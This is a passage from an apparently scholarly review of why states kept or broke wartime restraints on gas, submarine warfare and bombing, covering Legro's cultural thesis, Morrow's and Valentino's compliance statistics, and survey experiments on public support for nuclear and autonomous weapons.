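Military historians have often given three reasons for the non-use of gas in the Second World War: threats of retaliation, moral and legal opposition, and armies that were not ready. Price and Tannenwald argue that armies were not ready because moral and legal opposition had kept them from adopting gas as an ordinary weapon. This is plausible for the 1930s, though peacetime governments also kept other military budgets small. The argument explains less from 1942, when the United States was making gas on a huge scale.

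Their account is weakest outside the case of gas. Sinking liners had caused outrage since the *Lusitania*, and the Washington conference had wanted submarine captains who broke the rules to be tried as if for piracy. Governments had also publicly condemned the bombing of civilians. A special dread of gas can explain why that limit was different, but the argument is circular without evidence of the dread from before the war. In BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price says that the public grew used to pictures of civilians killed by bombs but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas. He adds that each year without gas strengthened the belief that nobody should use it. This explains well why the taboo grew after 1945, but it explains less about 1939, when Europe had seen more than a million gas casualties within living memory.

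In *Unthinkable and Tragic*, Dolan (2013) argues that a taboo can lose its hold on a person when it conflicts with another norm that the person feels bound to follow. Dolan uses psychological research on trade-offs between strongly held values to study Marshall's proposal to gas Japanese troops. As the army's chief of staff, Marshall also had a duty to limit American deaths. If Dolan is right, the taboo on gas was most likely to fail in a long and costly invasion, when leaders would have relied on it most.

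### Whether gas was worth using

In *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), the historian Bret Devereaux argues that strong armies gave up gas because it does not suit the way they fight. He thinks morality had little to do with it. He borrows the political scientist Stephen Biddle's idea of a "modern system" of warfare, which emerged from the First World War. In this system, troops survive by hiding and spreading out, and they attack by moving faster than the enemy can respond. Gas that lingers on the ground gets in their way, while gas that disperses quickly is expensive and hard to store.

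Protecting a soldier from gas also costs less than supplying a rifle. Devereaux prices a modern American gas mask with filters at about $270 and a protective suit at somewhat less, while a rifle costs about $700. No wearable armour can stop a one-ton bomb. Gas can also do less harm than its reputation suggests, even to unprotected people. In 1995 members of a Japanese cult released about five litres of the nerve agent sarin on crowded Tokyo subway trains, killing twelve people and injuring about a thousand, according to Devereaux. He concludes that an army would need tons of sarin to cause mass casualties in the open.

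Devereaux's argument also explains where gas returned. Iraq used it in the 1980s to stop massed Iranian infantry, and the Syrian government used it during long sieges against people with little protection. In both wars, weaker armies were fighting slow, static battles. A strong modern army could win such battles with ordinary weapons and would have gained little from gas.

Devereaux doubts that fear of retaliation mattered much in the Second World War, because the countries fighting it escalated in almost every other way. He finds it hard to believe that Stalin, with German troops close to Moscow, would have held back a weapon he thought could save him. This inference is reasonable, but Devereaux offers no Soviet record of the decision.

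The usefulness of gas explains when officials asked for it better than it explains why they did not get it. Dill proposed using it against invading troops crowded on English beaches, and Porter and Marshall wanted it against defenders dug into Pacific islands. Devereaux's objections are weakest for static targets like these. German officers advancing quickly through Poland and Russia showed no comparable interest. But the Allied troops on the Normandy beaches in 1944 were also a good target, and Germany did not use gas against them. Price and Tannenwald note that military establishments have often judged gas favourably and have never agreed that it was useless.

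Usefulness can also explain why the other limits failed, but only if we judge the weapons by what leaders expected of them rather than by what they achieved. American submarines were extremely effective once their torpedoes worked. British bombers often could not find a city in 1941, yet Britain widened its bombing because its air officers still believed in it. Here the usefulness explanation begins to overlap with Legro's, since beliefs about which weapons work are a large part of what he means by military culture.

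### Retaliation and readiness

Another explanation is that each side had enough gas to make the other fear retaliation. Overy, in his review of Dorsey's book, presumes that this risk deterred the Axis powers. But he points out that bombing a city also invited retaliation, and that did not stop anyone from doing it. In 2024 he still considered this an unresolved paradox and said that the origins of the particular dread of gas were not entirely clear.

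Differences in timing and vulnerability explain part of the paradox. At sea, Germany risked little from retaliation in kind because it soon had few merchant ships within British reach. When Britain began bombing east of the Rhine in May 1940, it expected heavier raids in return than it could deliver, so fear of retaliation clearly failed to restrain it. But Britain was then facing defeat in France, which made waiting look dangerous too. By 1942, much of the Luftwaffe was in Russia, and Britain had less to fear from German retaliation.

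Officials also could not introduce gas in small steps, the way Britain had widened its bombing, so they had to consider the enemy's full response before they began.

Readiness is a weaker explanation than it seems, because large stocks frighten an enemy but also give a government the means to attack. Overy notes that the Allies worried that an enemy who learned of gas stocks moved forward for retaliation might assume an attack was coming and strike first. Until 1941, lack of means probably restrained Britain and Germany more than fear did, and fear became more important as stocks and bomber fleets grew.

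| Explanation | Submarines | Bombing | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military culture | Fits Germany and Britain, but not the United States | Fits the RAF; German raids on Warsaw and Rotterdam fit less well | Fits most refusals, though the heads of the British and American armies each proposed first use |
| Strength of the formal rule | Fails: the strongest rule broke within weeks | Fits: the vaguest rule failed | Fails: a weaker rule than the submarine one held |
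| Special dread or taboo | Adds little: public outrage did not save the rule | Adds little: governments condemned bombing civilians and then did it | Helps explain why gas stood apart, but many officials were willing to use it |
| Military usefulness | Fits, especially for the United States | Fits only if leaders' beliefs count, because early night bombing achieved little | Fits fast campaigns, but not beaches and caves |
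| Fear of retaliation | Fits: Germany had little shipping left to lose | Fails in May 1940; fits better by 1942 | Fits Europe from about 1942, but not the last months against Japan |

None of the explanations fits all three cases without an exception. Fear of retaliation explains gas restraint in Europe best when combined with the dread that Price and Tannenwald describe, because that dread helps explain why leaders took the first use of gas so seriously. Military usefulness explains the submarine cases with the fewest additional factors. The bombing case is hard to explain without the RAF's faith in the bomber, which is the strongest part of Legro's argument.

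### How much the score can bear

The result of seven matches in eight cases depends heavily on how a few cases are coded. If the cases were independent and each prediction had an even chance of being right, a useless theory would match seven or more about 3.5 percent of the time. Recoding two of the seven matches as misses would lower the score to five, which a useless theory would equal or beat about 36 percent of the time. The cases were also not independent. Britain's and Germany's decisions not to use gas depended on each other, so counting them separately comes close to counting one outcome twice.

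At least two of Legro's codings are open to dispute. He counts Germany as restrained in the air because it avoided British cities for the first year of the war. But Germany bombed Warsaw heavily within weeks of the war's start, and a scholar studying its treatment of civilians generally might count that as escalation. On gas, he describes armies that disliked the weapon, but Dill and Marshall each proposed using it first while leading the British and American armies. Legro could answer that other officers resisted both men and that an institution's habits can outweigh its chief's views. That fits Britain in 1940, but in Washington in 1945 the army's Operations Division prepared the case for gas, and the sharpest recorded objection came from Leahy, an admiral who worked for the president.

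A deeper objection is that military culture may only reflect a country's strategic position. Britain lived on imported food and had the larger surface fleet, so its navy had good reason to dislike submarines, and its government tried to abolish them in 1921. Germany could not match that fleet, so it had good reason to invest in submarines, which could avoid it. If strategic position shaped both the culture and the decisions, culture might add nothing to the explanation.

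Legro's reply that the Royal Navy planned no submarine blockade even of Japan is somewhat persuasive, but bombing gives him a better example. London was large and within reach of German bombers, and in 1940 British air officers thought the Luftwaffe could hit back several times as hard. Britain therefore had reason to be cautious, even though the RAF believed in attacking. The RAF did hold back for eight months because it was weak, so Britain's position affected when it escalated, but the RAF's beliefs help explain why it wanted to escalate at all.

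The political scientist Michael Desch's *Culture Clash* (1998) reviews three generations of cultural theories, from the Second World War to the years after the Cold War, and concludes that they may usefully supplement realist theories. Legro's cases support a role of about that size for culture. In the American submarine decision, a strategic opportunity overrode the service's habits, while in British bombing the service's habits worked against strategic caution.

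Recent historians have mostly gone back to studying gas alone. Dorsey examines how close Britain, the United States and Canada came to using it, and shows how the threat affected their alliances and their preparations at home. Reviewing Dorsey, Overy asks for a study of what the Axis powers thought about gas and a comparison of gas with other weapons. Legro had attempted the comparison three decades earlier, and German decisions late in the war remain the most useful test of his explanation. German officers were careful with gas in the spring of 1945, when fear for their cities should have faded but a settled dislike of gas should not have. This supports Legro, unless the officers were mainly afraid of what the victors would do to them personally.

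## Statistical studies of compliance across many wars

Legro's score was based on eight cases from one war. Other political scientists have scored the conduct of hundreds of pairs of enemies, so their data can help show whether the pattern of 1939–1945 was typical. Two of the best-known studies seem to disagree. Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, found no evidence that treaties protect civilians from deliberate attack. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, found that treaties improve conduct, but only under certain conditions.

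### How a war becomes data

*Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) describes the dataset behind Morrow's results. The dataset covers the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each entry records one state's conduct toward one enemy on one subject, so France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War and Germany's treatment of French prisoners are separate entries. The nine subjects include gas, bombing, conduct at sea and the treatment of civilians. Morrow analyses declarations of war separately because a state cannot retaliate in kind for a surprise attack.

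The researchers gave each entry a score from 1 to 4 for how serious the breaches were and another for how often they happened. Morrow multiplies the two and sorts the results into four levels. "Full compliance" means no source reports a breach. "High compliance" allows minor breaches and infrequent major ones, while "low compliance" means major breaches were common. "Noncompliance" means major breaches were so extensive that the state was ignoring the rule. Of 947 entries, 41 percent showed full compliance, 32 percent high, 21 percent low and 6 percent noncompliance.

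A breach means conduct that goes against the most recent treaty or draft treaty on the subject, whether or not the state had accepted it. For bombing, the standard is a draft convention of 1938 that no government signed. Where the sources had no information, the researchers assigned scores on the assumption that even a disciplined army kills some prisoners, wounded men and civilians against orders, but that nobody used gas unless a specialist study reported it. They also counted a state without gas as complying, reasoning that it could have made some.

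### How closely enemies match each other

Morrow's 2009 book manuscript gives the fullest results. Its main analysis has 1,066 entries, from 533 pairs each entered once from either side. The two enemies were at the same level of compliance in 54 percent of pairs and more than one level apart in only 7 percent. A state's compliance was low or absent 4 percent of the time when its enemy complied fully and 60 percent of the time when its enemy ignored the rule.

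These figures do not prove that fear of retaliation made states comply. Nearly half of the matching entries come from pairs in which neither side broke the rule, and Morrow accepts that such states may have complied for their own reasons. A bitter war could also make both sides brutal without either copying the other. Each score covers a whole war, so it cannot show which side was responding to the other. Morrow tries to correct for each side's influence on the other by replacing the enemy's actual score with one predicted from other facts about the war, and the link between the two sides' conduct remains.

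The dates of first breaches suggest that states respond quickly. Morrow estimates that once one side has broken a rule, the other has about a five-in-six chance of breaking it within five days. But the second breach need not be a reprisal, and it may be much smaller or larger than the first.

Retaliation seems to stay within a single issue, such as bombing or gas. Morrow tested whether states that behaved worse than expected on one issue tended to face enemies that behaved worse than expected on another. Of 28 correlations, five passed a loose test of statistical significance, when chance alone would produce about three, and two of the five were in the opposite direction from what such retaliation would produce. Dönitz cited the bombing of German cities to justify harshness at sea, but this was therefore probably not typical. A state's own conduct was more consistent across issues, and states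 that behaved worse than expected on bombing also tended to do so on gas and at sea.

Morrow also lists sixteen entries in which one side behaved well while its enemy broke the rule heavily. Most of the well-behaved sides could do little to retaliate, as with North Korea under American bombing. He counts only seven that seem to have chosen restraint, mostly in treating enemy wounded.

### What ratification changes

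Simple counts show little benefit from treaties. When both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty, 23 percent of entries showed low compliance or noncompliance, compared with 30 percent otherwise. Morrow finds a clearer effect once he accounts for the enemy's conduct, the subject and the intensity of the war. In *Modeling Minutia* (2009), a technical supplement, he estimates that joint ratification roughly doubles how strongly a state responds to its enemy's breaches. Joint ratification therefore seems to encourage compliance when the enemy complies and harsher retaliation when it does not.

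Ratifying a treaty when the enemy had not made a difference only for democracies. The supplement uses non-democracies that had not ratified as its baseline, on a scale where the gap between gas and the treatment of civilians is about 1.5. Democracies that had not ratified scored 0.67 worse than the baseline, while democracies that had ratified when the enemy had not scored 0.50 better. Non-democracies that ratified when the enemy had not scored almost the same as the baseline. The poor record of democracies without a treaty comes partly from bombing, which no treaty in force covered and which democracies carried out on the largest scale. Excluding bombing reduces the 0.67 gap by about a third.

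States choose which treaties to join, which is a problem for all these estimates. A government that already intends to treat prisoners well gives up little by ratifying a convention on prisoners, while one that intends to mistreat them has a reason to stay out. Japan signed the 1929 Geneva convention on prisoners but did not ratify it, and in the Second World War it decided that humane treatment was not in its interest. Ratifying the convention might not have changed that decision. Morrow corrects for the influence of one enemy on the other, but this correction does not show how a state that ratified would have behaved if it had stayed out.

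Morrow can accept part of this objection, because in his theory treaties work partly by showing which states intend to comply. Some of his smaller results fit that view. Signing without ratifying had no significant effect on conduct, and non-democracies that ratified with reservations behaved slightly worse than those that ratified without them. But if ratification mainly reveals intentions, persuading a reluctant government to ratify would achieve much less than the estimates suggest.

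### Where soldiers can break the rules themselves

The subject of a rule mattered about as much as the enemy's conduct. Compliance was roughly one level worse, on a four-level scale, for the treatment of civilians than for gas. The table follows Morrow's ranking, from best compliance to worst, after he adjusts for other differences. The last column adds the levels of both enemies, so 2 means both complied fully and 8 means both ignored the rule.

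| Subject | Who can commit a breach | Pairs of enemies | Pairs with any breach | Average combined level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas and biological weapons | Only troops whose commanders issue the weapons | 102 | 23 | 2.49 |
| Ceasefires | Local commanders | 34 | 21 | 3.29 |
| Conduct at sea | Ship captains | 50 | 38 | 3.56 |
| Bombing | Pilots | 80 | 60 | 3.39 |
| Cultural property | Any soldier | 33 | 32 | 4.18 |
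| Enemy wounded | Any soldier | 59 | 57 | 4.24 |
| Prisoners of war | Any soldier | 85 | 79 | 4.64 |
| Civilians | Any soldier | 90 | 88 | 5.09 |

Morrow argues that compliance falls as more people gain the power to break a rule without permission. Soldiers can fire gas shells only if they are issued them, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. The enemy then has to guess whether the killing was policy or one man's crime, as Britain had to after the sinking of the *Athenia*.

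The coding rules produce part of the contrast in the fourth column. Where the researchers had no evidence, they assumed breaches against prisoners, the wounded and civilians, but none involving gas. The gap between gas and civilians still hardly narrows when Morrow drops the entries that rely on assumed breaches. A bigger problem is that the scope for individual breaches varies only from one subject to another, so the comparison rests on eight subjects, however many entries each contains. Gas also differs from the others in its usefulness and reputation.

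In Morrow's data, the worst conduct also comes mainly from state policy rather than uncontrolled soldiers. He divides the entries with breaches into 281 in which individuals acted against state policy and 281 in which the state probably or certainly ordered the breaches. Compliance stayed high in 67 percent of the individual cases but in only 42 percent of the state cases, and state policy accounts for 57 of the 61 entries at the lowest level of compliance. The scope for individual breaches helps explain why rules on prisoners fail so often. But governments ordered unrestricted submarine warfare and area bombing, so it explains little about why the limits on both collapsed in the Second World War while restraint on gas held.

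On subjects that officers control, both sides complied fully in 57 percent of pairs in which both had ratified a treaty, against 37 percent of pairs in which neither had. But 80 of the 119 pairs without a treaty are the bombing cases, so the comparison is largely between bombing and the other subjects. It cannot separate the effect of a treaty from the differences between the weapons.

### Treaties and the killing of civilians

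Valentino and colleagues studied interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and counted only the enemy civilians whom each side killed intentionally. States that had joined the Hague or Geneva conventions did not kill fewer than states that had not. The same was true of democracies that had joined and of wars in which both sides had joined. The result did not change when they left out the world wars, which could have dominated the sample.

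Valentino and colleagues argue that leaders attack civilians to force an early surrender or to cut the enemy's war production. British air officers gave both reasons for bombing German towns. States killed more civilians in long wars, in wars of attrition or against guerrillas, and when they had expansive war aims. Valentino and colleagues found no evidence that ethnic or religious differences between the enemies, or a state's form of government, explained how many civilians it killed.

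Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, reaches similar conclusions about motives from interstate wars between 1816 and 2003. He identifies two reasons states adopt a policy of attacking civilians. States that want to annex territory may try to remove people who could rebel later. Desperate states may attack civilians to keep fighting while limiting their own losses, hoping the enemy will give up. His main example of desperation is the British blockade of Germany in the First World War, which aimed to starve the country.

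Downes argues in *Targeting Civilians in War* that democracies have been especially likely to attack civilians when desperate. He thinks the United States was able to avoid doing so in Iraq in 1991 and 2003 because it quickly defeated much weaker armies, and that this restraint might not survive a war with a stronger enemy. His conclusion about democracies differs from that of Valentino and colleagues, who could not identify the exact cause of the disagreement but pointed to differences in method. Downes records only whether a state adopted a policy of attacking civilians, while they estimate how many it killed. He also leaves out states he judges were unable to kill enemy civilians, while they include every combatant and adjust for relative strength. This choice of sample could affect the comparison, because a democracy that bombs cities is more likely to have had the means to kill enemy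 civilians than a small state whose army never left home.

### Why the results seem to clash

Much of the conflict between Morrow's findings and those of Valentino's team arises because they measure different outcomes. Of Morrow's eight subjects, the treatment of civilians has the worst compliance record, and he notes that civilians often cannot retaliate against the army that harms them. A treaty that works through reciprocity should therefore help civilians least. A study of civilian deaths can find no benefit from treaties even if treaties help prisoners or deter the use of gas.

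The two studies also treat bombing differently. Morrow scores it separately from the treatment of civilians, as a subject without a treaty. A democracy that burned enemy cities but treated people under its occupation well would score badly where no treaty applied and well where one did, which would make ratification look valuable. The other study totals intentional deaths, so the bombing deaths would count against that state whatever treaties it had joined. This difference probably explains some of the disagreement about democracies that ratify.

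Downes's emphasis on desperation is harder to reconcile with Morrow's finding that first breaches usually come early. Morrow estimates that the daily risk of a first breach falls by more than half within a month. He found only nine cases in which a state first broke a rule on a serious scale after at least a year of war, and only one of those states, Serbia, was clearly losing. Its retreating army forced about 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners over the Albanian mountains in late 1915. But Morrow dates a state's first breach even if it was minor compared with later ones. A state that shot a few villagers in the first week and starved a city in the third year counts as an early violator, although Downes wants to explain the later decision. In Morrow's data, the losing side also had a worse overall record than other states.

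Early breaches often brought an advantage that retaliation could not cancel. Morrow examined seventeen serious first breaches that his model did not predict, and judged that in eleven of them the state would have gained even if its enemy had retaliated in kind. They include Italy's bombing of Ethiopia, Japan's use of gas in China and Germany's submarine campaign of 1939. Morrow made these judgments knowing how the wars had turned out, but they fit the theory of unequal risks well.

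All three samples consist of wars between states, but Fazal (2017) points out in *Rebellion, War Aims & the Laws of War* that most wars today are civil wars. She argues that rebels who want their own state are especially likely to follow the laws of war because they hope other states will recognize them. Their restraint depends more on how outside states see them than on what the enemy does. Chae argues in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts* that weak government armies lose control of their soldiers, who may then kill civilians without orders. A stronger army can prevent such killings, but it also makes a government that wants to kill civilians better able to do so.

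## Experiments on public support for restraint

Survey experiments avoid one weakness of the statistical studies, which is that states chose their own treaties. Researchers write several versions of a story about a war that differ in only one feature, and give each respondent one version at random. If support for a forbidden attack differs between the groups by more than chance would produce, the changed feature caused the difference.

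Most of these experiments test whether ordinary citizens treat a limit as absolute. If they do, a government that breaks it should lose public support, however useful the attack is. Otherwise, a leader who can point to a military advantage has much less to fear at home.

### Nuclear weapons and military advantage

Tannenwald based her argument for a nuclear taboo largely on what presidents and their advisers said. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested whether the American public shared that taboo. They described a terrorist weapons laboratory in Syria that the United States could destroy with either nuclear or conventional weapons, and varied how likely each was to succeed. Respondents were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when these were more likely than conventional weapons to destroy the target. Those who still objected seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent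 that would lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, which is closer to a fear of retaliation than to a taboo.

In one version, the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed as the conventional strike but would kill 25,000 Syrian civilians instead of 100. According to figures quoted in a reader's comment on Carpenter's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), 39 percent still preferred the nuclear strike and 52 percent would have approved of it. Some respondents would evidently have accepted a decision they would not have made themselves.

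An earlier poll by Sagan and Valentino, described in Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*, began with an Iranian attack on an American aircraft carrier that killed 2,403 sailors, the American death toll at Pearl Harbor. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) used a scenario modelled on Truman's choice in 1945. The United States could invade Iran and lose an estimated 20,000 soldiers, or try to end the war by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 60 percent supported the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, or five for each American soldier lost in an invasion. Sagan told The Harvard Crimson (2017) that support was still almost 60 percent when it would kill two million, or a hundred for each soldier, a difference in support too small to be statistically significant.

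Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty were more likely to approve (Stanford News, 2017). But the scenario offered only two ways to win, both terrible. Sagan and Valentino also ran a version with an equally effective diplomatic option, which is closer to what a government would normally seek first.

Later studies suggest that the 60 percent figure is a less stable measure of American opinion than it first seemed. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a series of online experiments, begun in 2019, using variations of the Iran scenario. It concludes that people have no general approach to nuclear weapons in war, because their answers depend heavily on the context, how they think about risk and their personal traits.

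For *Too brutal for war* (2026), Allison, Herzog and Sukin asked 1,046 American adults in January 2023 about military strikes in which the weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success all varied at random. Civilian deaths had the largest effect on support. This seems to contradict the Iran result, but each respondent in that experiment saw only one death toll and had to weigh it against American lives. People can ignore a death toll more easily when they have nothing to compare it with and when the alternative is losing their own country's soldiers.

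The type of weapon also mattered, even when deaths and effectiveness were equal. Respondents liked cyber attacks best, then conventional strikes and cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, then chemical, biological and, last, nuclear weapons. They often preferred a strike with a more acceptable weapon to one that would work better or kill fewer people. This supports Price and Tannenwald's claim that people judge some weapons by their category as well as by their effects. The order is less certain, because Allison and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Michal Smetana and others in which people objected more to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones. Neither experiment can show how people felt about gas in 1939.

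People answer questions about rules differently from questions about emergencies. In a survey by the Human Security Lab at UMass Amherst, 83 percent of Americans said that launching another nuclear strike on a populated area should never be legal. Many people probably support the rule in general but accept an exception when a scenario gives them a strong enough reason. The officials who drafted the pledges of 1939 held much the same views about their own rules.

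### When the enemy breaks the rule first

The treatment of prisoners of war is a direct test of reciprocity. The Geneva conventions forbid a state to mistreat prisoners even if the enemy mistreats that state's captured soldiers. *A Clash of Norms?* (Chu 2019) describes two ways learning this might affect people. They might come to oppose abuse unconditionally, or they might understand the law as a bargain and become more willing to support abusing prisoners if the enemy does.

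Chu's American experiments supported the second possibility. Respondents' views on how to treat prisoners depended on what the enemy had done, most strongly among those who believed that the United States was legally committed to treating prisoners humanely. Morrow found the same pattern in how states behaved when both had ratified a treaty. The duty is unconditional under the treaty text, but people who know about the duty seem to expect the enemy to honour it too.

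In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton tested whether public opinion could explain why democracies comply with the laws of war. The results gave qualified support to the idea that democracies comply when they expect the enemy to do the same. Both experiments suggest that an enemy's breach makes retaliation less politically damaging. If so, the bombs on London would have made the raid on Berlin easier for Churchill to explain.

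### Autonomous weapons and rivals

Public opinion took on unusual legal importance in the debate over autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human input once launched. The Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule exists. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, argued that autonomous weapons might violate the clause. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans and found that about 55 percent opposed such weapons.

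Michael Horowitz asked a version of Carpenter's question about autonomous weapons in 2016 and tested how added context changed the answers. Without added context, 48 percent of respondents opposed the weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Support rose when he told people that the weapons would protect American troops, that they would work better than the alternatives, or that other countries were developing them. He concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violated the public conscience.

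Carpenter objected that Horowitz had given respondents only arguments in favour of the weapons. He had not told them that the weapons might malfunction, kill civilians or make wars more likely, which were the worries her own respondents had volunteered. She also argued that a conscience is what people consult before anyone gives them a practical reason to ignore it. By her reading of his data, half of his respondents remained opposed even after hearing the case for the weapons.

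Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had left out the unfavourable conditions because Carpenter had already shown that people started out opposed, and he expected such conditions to increase their opposition. He also objected that her question did not separate opposition to autonomy from a dislike of all weapons.

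Both studies found that favourable arguments raise support. Horowitz's design is more useful for studying competitive pressure, because a government that wants to drop a restraint in wartime will make the arguments he tested. But his experiment included no opposing arguments. In a real debate somebody would answer the government, as the director of home defence answered Dill in 1940, and the net effect on support could be much smaller.

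American opinion has barely moved since then, at least on the basic question of whether to develop such weapons. In a Gallup poll of 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, 48 percent opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it, almost exactly Horowitz's figures. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported that support rose to 53 percent if another country was developing them. The comparison with Horowitz is rough because Gallup asked about a broader class of weapons, and Horowitz used a convenience sample of people who were easy to recruit, which does not represent the population.

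*AI on the Battlefield?*, a newer experiment with 2,500 American respondents, supports the finding about rivals more firmly. People who learned that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons became more supportive of the weapons, but their support for international cooperation to limit them did not change. Respondents could apparently want their country to build the weapons and still want an agreement to restrict them, a combination the Geneva Protocol allowed for gas.

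### Keeping a person in the decision

Pollsters who ask about autonomous weapons rarely name the alternative. *Algorithmic Aversion?* describes a June 2022 experiment that gave 999 Americans a specific one. They read about a United Nations force fighting the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force's commander wanted to strike a suspected training camp in a village and could send either of two drones. A human pilot would choose the target for one, and a computer program would choose it for the other. Both drones kept the troops out of danger, so the main difference was whether a person made the final decision.

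Only 7 percent of respondents chose the autonomous drone when they read nothing about its accuracy. The other groups read figures for the risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents. The study reports the changes as odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the autonomous drone in one group with the odds in another. The last three percentages in the table are estimates calculated from those ratios.

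| Risk of hitting civilians by mistake | Change in the odds from the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | – | 7% |
| Same for both drones | 2.0 times | About 13% |
| Somewhat higher with the human pilot | 10.2 times | About 60% |
| Much higher with the human pilot | 1.2 times, which could be chance | About 65% |

A modest advantage in accuracy therefore turned overwhelming opposition into majority support. Part of the original opposition came from an assumption that the autonomous drone would make more mistakes. In a separate survey of 300 people, respondents guessed that it would misidentify its target about 55 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the piloted drone. But this assumption cannot explain all of the opposition, because most people still wanted the human pilot when the risks were equal, and about a third did even when the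 pilot was much more likely to kill civilians.

Accountability mattered less than campaigners might expect. Telling one group that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful deaths did not make them significantly more willing to choose the autonomous drone. In another survey, 57 percent of 1,037 respondents thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than the others to choose it. These results are awkward for anyone who defends human approval mainly as a way of assigning responsibility. The public seems to value human involvement in the decision largely as a safeguard against mistakes, and would accept a machine that made fewer of them.

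*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, extended this work to the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of error, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, which answers the objection that using terrorists as targets had raised support in earlier experiments. Chinese respondents were more favourable to autonomous weapons overall.

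A larger survey suggests that people do distinguish between degrees of human control. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a seven-point scale (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026). The lowest-rated use in every country was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". Even so, its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. The six uses also differed in other ways, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of human control as the drone experiment does.

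Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw AI as dangerous were slightly more supportive of its military use, although the researchers had expected them to oppose it. One possible reason is that these people believed rivals would build the weapons anyway, but the survey could not test this.

Some opposition may be harder to shift. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) argues that the stability of people's views depends on whether they hold them as moral convictions, and on whether they object to the weapon itself or to what it might do. A person who objects to machines killing people at all has no reason to change their mind when the machines become more accurate.

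None of these experiments included a scenario in which an enemy would shoot first because it required fewer approvals. The closest design is *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, a registered plan to survey about 1,500 American adults in May 2026. It varies both the kind of decision, such as autonomous weapons or AI judges, and how the decision is governed. The registration contains no results.

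### War games and real decisions

War games have participants act as decision-makers and let their opponents respond. In October 2016 the London think tank Chatham House gathered 25 experts to play governments and other institutions after an imagined Chinese strike on a naval base in Vietnam using autonomous drones. The exercise explored how American and European reactions might differ, according to Discover's *Any Ban on Killer Robots Faces a Tough Sell*. It did not compare forces that required more human approval with forces that required less.

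RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) came closer to that comparison with a war game in which players could give their forces more or less autonomy. Some players changed the level of autonomy to signal resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. If governments did the same in a real crisis, a rule requiring human approval would be one of the first things they loosened. But the game had few players and no control group, and the players knew that nobody would die, so it can show a possible chain of events but not how likely it is.

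Surveys have a similar weakness, and most respondents will never have to make such a decision. But public opinion can influence the people who do. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which senior politicians changed their views on international issues after seeing polling data, and in which public resistance made military officers more wary of recommending force. These experiments also measured what officials said about hypothetical cases.

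Leaders also influence public opinion. In August 1945, 85 percent of Americans told pollsters that they approved of the atomic bombings, which Truman had ordered without consulting the public. Army planners that summer also expected to win over a public that mostly opposed using gas. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review essay on the nuclear experiments, accepts that they have produced impressive evidence about public attitudes but argues that theoretical problems limit how well they can explain why states have not used nuclear weapons.

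Opinion can move differently in a real crisis than the scenarios suggest. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded* reports a survey that was under way during a bombing campaign against Iran. Among Americans with military training, the share who wanted the president to keep sole authority over nuclear weapons fell by 10 percentage points as the campaign went on.

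## How restraints returned after wars, and which were given up again

A limit that collapses in one war can become law again afterwards. The submarine rules of 1936 stayed in force after 1945, although the main navies on both sides had broken them. Governments banned area bombing in 1977, thirty-two years after the last raids on Japan. In 1993 they opened a treaty against gas that went much further than the Geneva Protocol. But restoring a rule is easier than getting states to follow it. Five European states have since given up a restraint altogether, leaving the treaty against anti-personnel landmines between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia.

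### Merchant ships after 1945

The submarine rule did not have to be renewed after the war, because its signatories had agreed in 1936 to keep it "without limitation of time". The Nuremberg judges upheld it, although they did not base Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of it. However, Mallison and Mallison report that a British military court convicted Moehle, the commander of a submarine flotilla, for passing on Dönitz's order against rescue with examples that showed approval of killing survivors. The Allies had sunk ships without warning as a matter of policy, but they had given their submarine crews no general order to kill survivors, so they could punish Moehle without condemning their own submarine orders.

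The war had also made it harder to say which ships deserved protection. In 1940 Britain began refusing port facilities throughout the Commonwealth to any ship without a British warrant, which pushed neutral ships into Allied service. Mallison and Mallison argue that these ships were part of the naval war effort and that the Nuremberg judges were wrong to treat them as protected neutrals. The United States rejected that reasoning when Germany used it in the First World War but later acted on it against Japan.

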